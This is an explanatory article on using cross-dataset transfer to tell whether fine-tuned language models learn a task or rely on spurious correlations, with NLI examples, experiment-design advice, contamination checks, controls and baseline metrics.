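# Cross-dataset transfer as a test of whether fine-tuned language models learn a task or exploit spurious correlations

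## What is a shortcut, and why can the usual test not reveal it?

Cross-dataset transfer checks what a language model has learned from its training data. A researcher trains the model on one dataset, tests it on another built for the same task, and compares the scores. Researchers use it because a model can do well on a dataset by picking up accidental patterns in it, and the standard test does not detect this. Transfer sometimes does, but its results are easy to overinterpret.

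### Fine-tuning and the held-out test

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, though some models, such as BERT, fill in blanked-out words instead. Developers train the model to do this on an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the model learns a great deal about language and the world from pretraining.

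One way to turn a pretrained model into a system that sorts email into spam and not spam is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a labelled dataset for one task. A labelled dataset is a collection of inputs, each paired with the correct answer, which usually comes from a person. In the method Jurafsky and Martin describe, an engineer adds a small classifier on top of the pretrained network, feeds in the labelled examples, and adjusts the classifier's weights (and often some of the network's own) until the outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies a rule for the model to follow, so it can learn any rule that produces the right labels.

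To find out whether a fine-tuned model works on examples it has not seen, researchers shuffle the dataset before training and set part of it aside. The score on that held-out part is the in-domain score. This test is good at detecting memorisation, because a model that had only stored the training answers would fail on new questions. Shuffling makes the held-out examples a fair sample of the same material, but it also spreads the accidental patterns evenly across both parts.

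### A shortcut in the SICK dataset

Much of the evidence about such patterns comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence bears on another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis. It answers "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. These pairs come from SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 English sentence pairs that Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, built for a research competition:

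| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Two teams are competing in a football match | Two groups of people are playing football |
| Contradiction | The brown horse is near a red barrel at the rodeo | The brown horse is far from a red barrel at the rodeo |
| Neutral | A man in a black jacket is doing tricks on a motorbike | A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel |

The organisers wanted a dataset that would force systems to work out how the words of a sentence combine. They started from descriptions of photographs and video clips, and wrote up to three variants of each sentence: one with a similar meaning, one with an opposite meaning, and one that reused most of the words to say something different. For example, they gave "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" an opposite meaning by adding "not", and reshuffled its words so that a fish was hunting for a turtle.

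Inserting "not" is the obvious way to write an opposite, and Marelli and colleagues report that checking for negative words is enough to find 86.4% of the contradiction pairs in their dataset. They call this approach very brittle because it would have failed if they had also sometimes added negation to the reshuffled sentences. For example, "A fish is not hunting for a turtle" contains a negative word but does not contradict a sentence about a sea turtle hunting for fish.

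The 86.4% comes from Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), one of the competing teams. In *Illinois-LH*, they trained a classifier whose only input was whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". With one yes/no input, it could give at most two different answers, and the results by label show that it answered "contradiction" when one of these words was present and "neutral" otherwise. On a separate set of trial pairs, it correctly labelled 86.4% of the contradictions, 85.4% of the neutral pairs and none of the entailments. Its overall accuracy was 61.0%, not much higher than the 56.7% that always answering "neutral" would get on the competition's test set. But it did better on contradictions than the team's full system, which used more than a hundred features and found 77.0% of them.

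The 86.4% is the share of contradictions that contain a negative word. The share of pairs with a negative word that are contradictions is a good deal lower, because neutral pairs outnumber contradictions in SICK by about four to one and the check wrongly flags 14.6% of neutral pairs. If the trial pairs have the same mix of labels as the training set, at most about three in five of the flagged pairs are contradictions.

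### Task features and spurious correlations

A task feature is a property of the input that, by the task's definition, helps determine the correct label. In NLI, one such property is whether the two sentences can both be true. A spurious correlation is a link between an input property and the label that holds in a dataset but doesn't follow from the task's definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation.

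A system must take the word "not" into account to do NLI properly, because it is part of what a sentence means. But the link between the mere presence of a negative word and the label "contradiction" is spurious. For example, "Nobody is in the pool" entails "No man is in the pool", even though both sentences are negative. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that such patterns do not make the label of any single example wrong. The fault lies in which examples ended up in the sample.

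Gururangan and colleagues studied two much larger NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, whose makers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. The workers had to write many sentences quickly, and they fell into habits. To contradict a premise, they negated it or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause. A simple word-counting classifier that never saw the premise could therefore label 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the same answer. Some patterns are odder than negation. *HypoNLI* (2020) found that 85.2% of hypotheses containing the phrase "video games" were labeled "contradiction".

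This evidence shows that datasets contain shortcuts, but not that language models use them. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on fine-tuned models, mostly ones with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It reports that NLI models tend to answer "contradiction" when a word like "never" or "no" appears.

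### Why a random split hides it

SICK's organisers split their dataset at random into two halves, with every label equally represented in both, so each half has 712 contradictions. The same procedure had produced the sentences in both halves, so the negative-word rule that a model learns from the training half will work about as well in the test half. More generally, Du and colleagues point out that test sets drawn this way share the biases of the training data, so a model that has learned only superficial patterns can still get an acceptable score.

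On MultiNLI, relying on a shortcut might barely lower the held-out score. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counted 1,521 entailment pairs containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in a training set of 206,175 examples. The negative-word rule gives the wrong answer on these pairs. A model that got all of them wrong would lose about 0.7 percentage points on a random sample of the same data, which is too small a drop to notice.

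Shortcuts also occur outside language. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of further pictures with the same layout could distinguish these rules. The data also don't determine which rule is the intended one, because the people who set the task decide that.

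Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. This usually covers the same rules as the definition above. The definitions differ when a spurious correlation also holds in the new test data, because a rule that relies on it keeps working even though it has nothing to do with the task.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found that held-out scores from random splits were better than scores on fresh samples of similar text for all seven language tasks they tested. The gap was widest on a task where a classifier on top of BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The classifier made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on sentences from a different collection of books. Shortcuts may not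 explain the whole drop, since the fresh text also differed in ordinary ways such as its date, but testing only on a random split would have missed the drop whatever its cause.

### A toy case with two datasets

Suppose datasets A and B are for the same task, and each has two equally common labels. A task feature indicates the right label in 85% of the examples in both datasets. Another property is unrelated to the task but happens to match the label in 95% of the examples in A and 50% of those in B, which is no better than chance.

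A model trained on A does best by following the irrelevant property. If this property and the task feature err independently, the irrelevant property is right and the task feature wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of examples in A, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The irrelevant property is therefore right in about three-quarters of the examples where the two disagree, and no rule that uses only these two properties can exceed 95% accuracy. In B, the corresponding figures are 7.5% and 42.5%, so the task feature is right in 85% of disagreements.

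| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A (follows the shortcut) | 95% | 50% |
| Trained on B (follows the task feature) | 85% | 85% |

A researcher who had only dataset A would be pleased with the top left score. Given both models, this researcher would also prefer the one that ignores the task, because it scores ten points higher on the held-out examples from A. On B, that model does worse than the other, and its 50% is no better than giving the same answer every time.

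This suggests that if one model does well on its own dataset but much worse on another, while a model trained on that other dataset does well on both, then the first model relied on a shortcut and the second learned a task feature. This inference is correct in the toy case, but it depends on three assumptions that real datasets often violate.

A drop in accuracy on a second dataset is evidence of a shortcut only if the label means the same in both datasets. In SICK, a pair is a contradiction if the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true. SNLI's crowd workers had a looser instruction, to write something "definitely not true" given the premise. The example in their guidelines, which Gururangan and colleagues reproduce, pairs the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". These contradict each other only if the pets are the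 same dogs at the same moment, so on a strict reading of SICK's definition the pair is neutral. A model could therefore learn SNLI's version of the task perfectly and still lose accuracy on SICK without using a shortcut.

Cross-dataset transfer can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut differs between the datasets. Negative words are associated with contradiction in SICK, SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model that relies on them could transfer among the three without the sharp drop in accuracy that would expose it.

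Training pushes a model towards the more predictive feature, but ease of learning matters too. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to prefer simpler patterns even when all the available features predict the label equally well. A 2026 experiment, *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, tested which feature a small language model follows when two are equally predictive. In one case the training data consisted of Spanish code and English prose, so language and type of text predicted the label equally well. The fine-tuned model sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. The experiment ran 1,326 such comparisons among 37 features. A single "strength" score for each feature predicted which one the model would follow in 92.4% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.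 An automated research system carried out much of the work, and the author put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%.

Because the competing features were always equally predictive, these experiments don't show how large a gap in predictive power a strong feature can overcome. If it can overcome a gap of ten points, a model trained on A in the toy case might instead follow an easy task feature, even though the shortcut is more predictive. It would then score 85% on both datasets, and those scores would not reveal that A contained a shortcut. There is some evidence that the strength of a spurious correlation does not determine the outcome on its own. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation and found that models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level.

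## How is a train-on-one, test-on-another experiment designed?

A transfer score can be low because the target dataset is harder, the source dataset was too small, or the prompt was bad. It can be high because the model could already do the task before fine-tuning or had seen the test questions. A good design rules out as many of these explanations as possible to isolate the effect of the source data.

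### Choosing and matching the datasets

The two datasets should define their labels in the same way but differ in everything else, including where the text comes from, how people collected it, and who labelled it. Any other similarity can leave the same shortcut in both. SNLI and MultiNLI take their premises from different kinds of text, but their crowd workers followed very similar instructions. Because of this similarity, Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) assume in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* that the labels mean the same thing in both datasets. The similar instructions probably also explain why both contain the negation shortcut.

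Shared annotators cause a similar problem. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six datasets to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. Three other language models scored every conversation under four prompts each, and the researchers averaged the twelve scores. This gave all six datasets the same definition of naturalness, as the design requires. But if the labelling models shared a bias, such as scoring long answers higher, a fine-tuned model that learned the bias would do well on all six. Two of the datasets were also the preferred and rejected conversations from a single collection, so they were hardly independent.

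A probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, can measure how different two datasets are. This takes little compute because the language model needs no fine-tuning. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained models to imitate chatbot users on seven datasets and trained a probe to tell each pair of datasets apart. It reports that the more easily the probe separated two datasets, the worse the models transferred between them. However, the probe only detects differences in the text, and two datasets with very different text can still share a shortcut.

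Next, the two datasets' labels have to fit one scheme. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative and tested it on Yelp reviews, which have one to five stars. They counted ratings below 3.5 as negative and the rest as positive, so a model that classified a lukewarm three-star review as positive was marked wrong. They could also have reasonably dropped the three-star reviews. Researchers should choose the mapping before seeing any transfer scores, so that they can't tune it to the results. Even after mapping, the annotators of the two datasets may have meant different things by the same label.

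Training size and label balance should be equal too. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained detectors of made-up content on two datasets, one with 4,250 examples and a positive rate of 53%, the other with 12,826 examples and a positive rate of 5.6%. The smaller dataset transferred better. The paper credits its denser labels, but the datasets also differed in size and content, so the experiment can't separate these causes. F1 scores depend on how common the positive label is, so the unequal balance also made them incomparable between the two directions. Balancing the test sets as well avoids this problem, and always guessing the same label then gets the same accuracy on both.

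Matching training sets by size can mean discarding most of the larger one. SICK's training half has 712 contradictions, so a training set with equal numbers of all three labels can have at most 3 × 712 = 2,136 pairs. Matching that size would mean discarding more than 99% of SNLI's 570,000 pairs, which may leave too few to learn the task from. When Yang and colleagues went from 2,000 to 4,000 training examples on PAWS, a dataset of paraphrases, held-out accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.2%. A sensible approach is to run the matched comparison first, then repeat it with the full datasets to see whether the conclusion holds.

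### Duplicates and contamination

Datasets with a common origin may share sentences. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr photographs, and some of SICK's sentences come from another set of Flickr captions. SICK's test set could therefore contain captions that are also in SNLI's training set.

The search for duplicates should cover near matches as well as exact ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which altered copies of test examples, with words masked or noise added, raised scores almost as much as clean copies did. One option is to flag pairs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.8, the example threshold in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For NLI, the search should compare premises separately from hypotheses, because one caption can appear with several hypotheses.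 It is better to delete duplicates from the training data than from the test data, so that the test set stays the same for every model and for other researchers.

Overlap between the target's test set and the model's pretraining data is harder to deal with, because researchers usually can't inspect the pretraining data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 language models and found information about such overlap for only nine.

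Researchers can check directly whether a base model, which has had pretraining but no further tuning, has trained on the test questions. They give the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answers. If it writes out other test questions word for word, with their answers, it has almost certainly trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied this check to four public base models and 20 benchmarks. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85.4% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science quiz, while the other three reproduced none. A clean result is weaker evidence than a leak, because a model can remember an answer without reciting the question.

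The paper recalculates each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong. That penalty is reasonable for ranking base models, but it would distort a transfer experiment. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. For a transfer experiment, it makes more sense to drop the leaked questions for every model or use a different base model.

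*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit for models available only through a paid interface. The audit compares how well a model predicts certain words of a text with and without other texts from the same dataset placed in front. The added texts tend to help if the dataset is new to the model and to interfere if the model has memorised it. On 11 base models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen got a higher contamination score than an unseen one about 95% of the time. The signal mostly survived later fine-tuning. But the method pools weak evidence across a dataset, and tests on single examples do little better than chance, so an audit like this can flag a dataset as probably contaminated but can't identify which questions to remove.

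The safest target dataset is one the model can't have seen, because the dataset's creators wrote it after the model's training ended or kept it private. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of AI institutes, recommends keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private for this reason.

### Fixing the prompt and the settings

Both datasets should use the same prompt template, with the same instruction, field order and label words, because the template can affect a model's output. Yang and colleagues tested their models on tasks other than the ones used for fine-tuning. All their prompts opened with the same three hash signs, and models fine-tuned on classification mostly responded to requests for a summary with label words. After the researchers removed the shared opening, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, though it still failed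 at writing questions.

This was transfer between tasks, and the effect may be much smaller between two datasets for one task. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned models to answer a classification question with a single token. Performance did not change when they paraphrased the question or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0". This may be partly because the models were ignoring the question. After training on harmful requests, a model asked "is the user French?" answered "yes" to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered correctly before training. So a researcher can't assume that rewording the instruction for the target dataset will make the model apply a different rule.

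The researcher must also pick a learning rate, a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and, for some tasks, a threshold above which a probability counts as "yes". All of these choices should be made using held-out source data. Picking the checkpoint that does best on the target uses the target's labels, so the result is no longer a pure transfer score. NAAIMES describes tuning on the data used for the final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to bring out a model's abilities. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) avoids this mistake by setting a probe's threshold on held-out data from the probe's own training dataset, then applying it unchanged to the other dataset.

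It is easy to break this rule slightly. Martin and Roger trained models on ControlArena, a collection of AI agent transcripts, and chose the learning rate that worked best on its test set. They then used the same rate for models trained on other data, which probably favours the ControlArena model in comparisons.

### Running several seeds

A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Talman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with five seeds per condition. For their standard models, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.20 to 0.26 points on held-out data from the same dataset and 0.57 to 0.94 points on other datasets. Two models with equal in-domain accuracy can therefore differ noticeably in their accuracy on other datasets by chance.

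With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a gap between two single runs has to exceed about two points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With five runs on each side, a little over one point is enough. These figures come from models trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, and the spread is probably larger with two thousand. If the researcher trains on a random subset of a dataset, they should also draw a new subset for each seed.

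### Filling the whole matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores. These are the average accuracies of Talman and colleagues' standard models, using the MultiNLI test questions from the same genres as its training data:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
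| SNLI | 90.8% | 77.3% | 57.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 86.5% | 56.6% |
| SICK | not run | not run | not run |

Comparing the models down the columns of the table is fairer, because both answer the same questions. The SNLI model trails by 9.2 points on MultiNLI, and the MultiNLI model trails by 8.0 on SNLI. Along the rows, the SNLI model loses 13.5 points when it moves to MultiNLI, while the MultiNLI model loses only 3.7 when it moves to SNLI, which makes MultiNLI look like much better training data. Most of that apparent difference came from the difficulty of the tests. MultiNLI seems to be the harder one, since a model trained on it gets only 86.5% there, compared with 90.8% for the SNLI model on SNLI.

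Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, used the same idea to test whether models scored lower on a test set because they relied on shortcuts or because the set was harder. They first compared each model's score on an ordinary test set with its score on one built to defeat shortcuts. They then kept the harder test set and changed only the training data. The fine-tuned models still did much worse when trained on the ordinary data, so the difficulty of the test could not explain the gap.

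Talman and colleagues conclude from the scores of about 57% that the other two datasets are a poor fit for SICK. They may well be right, since always answering "neutral" would get nearly the same score. But the table has no row for a model trained on SICK, so it does not show how well RoBERTa could have done on that dataset.

### Four controls

The easiest control to run is the untuned model, prompted to do the target task, which shows whether the ability was there before fine-tuning. On two sentiment datasets, the best of Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models only matched untuned Llama-2, so a good transfer score on those datasets is no evidence that the model learned anything useful from Amazon reviews. The fine-tuned models did better than the untuned one on paraphrase and NLI tasks.

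A poor prompt makes this control unreliable. Weber and colleagues found that, of the many choices they varied for prompted models, the wording of the instruction for the test question had by far the largest effect. The method of extracting an answer also matters. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026), an untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, when it had to pick a letter, but 55.2% when the researchers took the ending to which it gave the highest probability. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the second method gave the higher score. A researcher who used the wrong method would greatly overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, so it is worth trying several prompts and both methods on source data first.

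A control model trained on the target dataset shows whether the target is learnable. If this model also fails, the labels may be too noisy or the model too weak, and poor transfer reveals little about the source. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this control on probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes transferred badly, but refitting them on each dataset recovered a usable signal, so the information was present but the transferred probe used the wrong direction to read it. A full matrix of training and test datasets already includes this control on its diagonal. The control isn't always an upper limit on performance. On film dialogue, three of Shah and colleagues' models trained on other datasets had slightly lower error than the one trained on film dialogue, though the table doesn't report the spread across seeds, so the difference could be noise.

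Fine-tuning also teaches a model the answer format, the frequency of each label and the style of the source text. To find out how much these contribute, the researcher trains another model on the source dataset after randomly shuffling its labels. The texts and label counts stay the same, but the texts no longer predict the labels. If this model improves on the untuned one as much as the model trained on the correct labels does, the improvement did not come from learning the task or a shortcut. Both models should train for the same number of steps, because a model that trains for long enough can memorise random labels.

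Shah and colleagues ran a similar control on a different part of the training data. They found that models gave better ratings when they had also trained on written explanations of the ratings. They then replaced the explanations with words drawn at random from all the explanations. On a dataset of Amazon product questions, the mean squared error was 0.0169 without explanations, 0.0148 with random words and 0.0117 with real explanations, so about 40% of the improvement did not require the explanations to make sense.

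Finally, a model can be trained on both datasets. If it does well on both, incompatible demands between the datasets don't explain why a source-only model fails on the target. The combined training set should be the same size as the others, with half from each dataset, so that extra data can't explain the result. Shah and colleagues kept to 10,000 examples when they mixed their six datasets. For naturalness, the mixed model had lower error than the model trained on that dataset alone on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. Doing well on both datasets is only limited evidence that a model has learned the task, since it can learn to recognise which dataset an example comes from and use a different shortcut for each.

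*The Confidence Manifold* includes a variant that avoids this problem by leaving the target dataset out of the training mixture. This variant tests whether variety in the source data helps, and it needs at least three datasets. Training Mistral-7B on three datasets raised transfer to a fourth by 42 percentage points for one target and 33 for another, but the gain for the older GPT-2 models was at most 5.2 points.

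### How the fine-tuning method can change the score

Fine-tuned models commonly produce labels in one of two ways. One is through a classifier head, a small classifier added on top of the network. The head starts with random weights, so it has to learn what each label means from the source data alone. The other is to output the label as a word from the model's vocabulary, such as "positive". The model then starts with what it learned about that word in pretraining, which could help it on the target data even if the source data are misleading.

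The choice between using a classification head and answering in words also affects the controls. An untrained head gives arbitrary answers, so the untuned model has to answer in words even if the fine-tuned models use a head. If the fine-tuned models answer in words, the researcher should compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, as Yang and colleagues did. Otherwise a model that answers "good" instead of "positive" will appear to have failed the task.

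The difference between the methods is modest in-domain. Sood and Savelka found that a new head beat generated labels by 2–3% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with no significant difference above 3 billion. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found that a head matched or beat instruction-based fine-tuning when each patent had a single label. These results don't show which method transfers better, because a head that fits the source dataset more closely might also fit its shortcuts more closely.

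Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, which uses fewer computing resources than updating all the weights. This might improve transfer by preserving more of what the model learned before fine-tuning, or it might limit the model to simple patterns that hold only in the source. Sood and Savelka used LoRA for all their fine-tuned models, so their comparison of outputs is fair but doesn't show whether LoRA helps or hurts transfer. A researcher should use one fine-tuning method throughout the matrix. Comparing methods requires repeating the matrix, changing only the method and the learning rate, which should be tuned separately for each method. Martin and Roger found this tuning to be important with LoRA.

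### A checklist for two datasets and two directions

1. Write down the label definition and the mapping for datasets A and B before running anything.
2. Remove near-duplicates of each test set from the other dataset's training data, and check the base model for contamination.
3. Draw training sets of equal size and label balance. Set aside validation data from each dataset, and balance the test sets.
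4. Fix the prompt template, the label words and the fine-tuning method.
5. Test the untuned model on A and B.
6. Train the models in the table with five seeds each, choosing all settings on validation data from the training source.
7. Test every model on both A and B, and report the mean and spread for every cell.

| Training data | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Transfer to B, and the in-domain score on A |
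| B | 5 | Transfer to A, and the in-domain score on B |
| A with shuffled labels | 5 | Control for transfer to B |
| B with shuffled labels | 5 | Control for transfer to A |
| Half A, half B | 5 | Shows whether one model can do both |

That makes 25 training runs and 50 test scores, plus two scores for the untuned model. Trying three learning rates adds six runs if the researcher searches with one seed, keeps the best run as one of the five, and reuses the chosen rates for the shuffled labels. Repeating everything with a second fine-tuning method doubles the total.

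## What score must a transferred model beat?

The usual reference point is the majority baseline, the accuracy from giving every test example the most common label without reading the text. This baseline depends on how common each label is, so an accuracy of 55% would be good if five labels were equally common but poor if one label covered 90% of the examples.

### The most common label in which dataset?

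Within a single dataset, it hardly matters whether the baseline uses the most common label from the training data or the test data. Marelli and colleagues took the most common label from SICK's training half, and it was also the most common in the test half because both halves had the same mix of labels. In a transfer experiment, the source and target datasets can have different most common labels, so there are two possible baselines.

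One baseline gives every target example the source's most common label. This is the fair comparison for testing whether the model learned anything from the source beyond how often each label occurs. But it can be unstable. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so a tiny difference in the counts decides which one the baseline uses. On SICK, labeling every pair "contradiction" would score 14.5%, "entailment" 28.7% and "neutral" 56.9%.

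Always predicting the target's most common label is a stricter baseline, because it uses label counts that the transferred model never had. No method that ignores the input can beat it on average, since random guessing scores a weighted average of the labels' shares, which can't exceed the largest share. A score clearly above this baseline therefore shows that the model's answers depend on the input in a way that fits the labels. Beating only the baseline set by the source's most common label doesn't show this, because the model may just often predict a label that happens to be common in the target. Below, "majority baseline" means the one based on the target.

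### Eighteen runs on SICK

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six NLI models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on the two combined, and tested all of them on SICK. Four of the models (BiLSTM-max, HBMP, ESIM and KIM) didn't use a pretrained language model. ESIM + ELMo took features from one, and the sixth model was a fine-tuned BERT. They did not train on SICK because it is small, so they could test on all 9,840 of its pairs. These are the accuracies:

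| Model | Trained on SNLI | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 54.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| HBMP | 53.1% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| ESIM | 54.3% | 47.9% | 54.5% |
| KIM | 55.8% | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| ESIM + ELMo | 56.7% | 51.4% | 57.1% |
| BERT | 56.9% | 55.0% | 59.1% |

The paper reports that accuracy fell between 19.0 and 33.7 points from each run's in-domain score, but it gives no majority baseline. In SICK's published label counts, 5,595 of the 9,840 pairs are neutral (2,805 in the training half and 2,790 in the test half), so always answering "neutral" would score 56.9%. Fifteen of the 18 runs scored below this baseline, one tied with it and two scored above it, though the paper does not make this comparison.

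The drops alone are misleading. Of the models trained on MultiNLI, BERT had the largest drop (29.0 points) and BiLSTM-max the smallest (19.0), yet BERT had the highest accuracy on SICK. BERT's accuracy fell further because it started at 84.0% in-domain, compared with 73.1% for BiLSTM-max.

The best system in the original competition, which could train on SICK's training half, scored 84.6% on the test half, so SICK is learnable. The transferred models had plenty of room to do better, though part of their gap from that score arises because SICK defines contradiction more strictly.

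### How a score near the baseline can hide real signal

More than half of the pairs in SICK are neutral, which a model can't learn from training on SNLI, so it can lose a lot of accuracy by predicting the other two labels too often. The accuracies therefore don't establish that most of these models learned nothing that carries over to SICK.

Recall is the share of a label's examples that a model labels correctly. A model with a recall of 80% on entailment, 80% on contradiction and 40% on neutral would get 3,396 of SICK's 4,245 entailment and contradiction pairs right, but only 2,238 of its 5,595 neutral pairs. Its accuracy would be 57.3%, barely above the baseline, although it clearly distinguishes the labels. The table compares this hypothetical model with two ways of guessing. Its macro-F1, which the next part defines, is calculated by assuming that its errors are split evenly between the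 two wrong labels.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 56.9% | 33.3% | 0.24 |
| Random, each label equally often | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.31 |
| Imagined model | 57.3% | 66.7% | 0.57 |

The paper doesn't give recall for each label, so it is hard to tell whether the real models were more like the first row or the last. The few mistakes it prints from BERT on SICK include neutral pairs labeled as contradictions, so BERT wasn't answering "neutral" every time. Recall for each label would settle the question, and a researcher can compute it from the existing predictions.

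*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) shows how much a preference for one label can lower a model's score. The researchers removed every noun from MultiNLI's questions and measured how much of its lead over chance (a third, with three labels) each model kept. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the altered questions and kept only 22% of its lead. The researchers then subtracted each label's average score across all questions before picking the highest, which removes a constant preference without using the correct labels. With this "centred" accuracy, the model kept 49% of its lead. Centring suits MultiNLI because its labels are about equally common, but on SICK it could also remove a justified preference for "neutral".

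### Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each label. Opitz (2024) calls it macro recall in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* and explains it as the chance of a correct answer when one picks a label at random and then an example with that label. Any strategy that guesses without using the input has an expected score of one divided by the number of labels, whatever the label frequencies in the target dataset. Balanced accuracy is therefore the most useful single number for comparing transfer between datasets with different label frequencies.

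Balanced accuracy does not show precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news classifiers on topics they had not seen in training, where the positive class made up 11.9% of articles instead of 46.1%. The selected classifier still had a balanced accuracy of 94.75%, but its precision fell from 99.3% to 70.1%. Balanced accuracy also gives more weight to each example of a rare label. In SICK, one contradiction pair counts as much as about four neutral ones, so a few disputed contradictions can move the score noticeably.

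F1 is the harmonic mean of a label's precision and recall, and macro-F1 is usually the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. Some papers instead use the name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5, so a paper that reports macro-F1 should give the formula.

Macro-F1 also depends on label frequency. A classifier with 90% recall on both of two labels has a macro-F1 of 0.90 if the labels are equally common, and 0.79 if one of them makes up a tenth of the data. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) found macro-F1 robust to label frequency in a simulation with two labels, but that result doesn't hold in general. In the fake-news test, the classifier's F1 on the positive class fell from 0.99 to 0.81. With the same recall and false-alarm rate but the original share of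 positives, it would have been about 0.94, so roughly three-quarters of the fall came from the change in label frequency.

A mistake with macro-F1 can make a failed transfer look worse than it was. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a model on one collection of Urdu news and tested it on another with about equal numbers of real and fake articles. The model labelled 99.7% of the test articles fake. Haroon reports an accuracy of 0.501 and a macro-F1 of 0.005, but these can't both be right. An accuracy of 0.501 implies an F1 of about 0.67 for "fake" and 0.005 for "real", which average to 0.34. That is about what any model that almost always gives the same answer would score on balanced data with two labels. The reported figure appears to be the F1 for "real" alone.

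For models that give each example a score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. With three labels, as in NLI, researchers can compute AUROC for each label against the rest and average the results. Because AUROC uses only the ranking of examples, it doesn't depend on the threshold that turns scores into labels or on how common the positive label is. This helps in transfer because a threshold chosen on the source dataset is often wrong for the target.

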